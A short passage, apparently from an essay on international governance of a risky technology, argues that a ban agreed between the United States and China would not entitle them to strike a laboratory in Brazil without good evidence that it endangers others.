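Even if the United States and China agreed to a ban out of self-interest, Brazil could be in the position of company C, which never asked for the rule. That agreement would not give the two countries the right to bomb a Brazilian laboratory. They would still need good evidence that the laboratory was putting other people's lives at serious risk.
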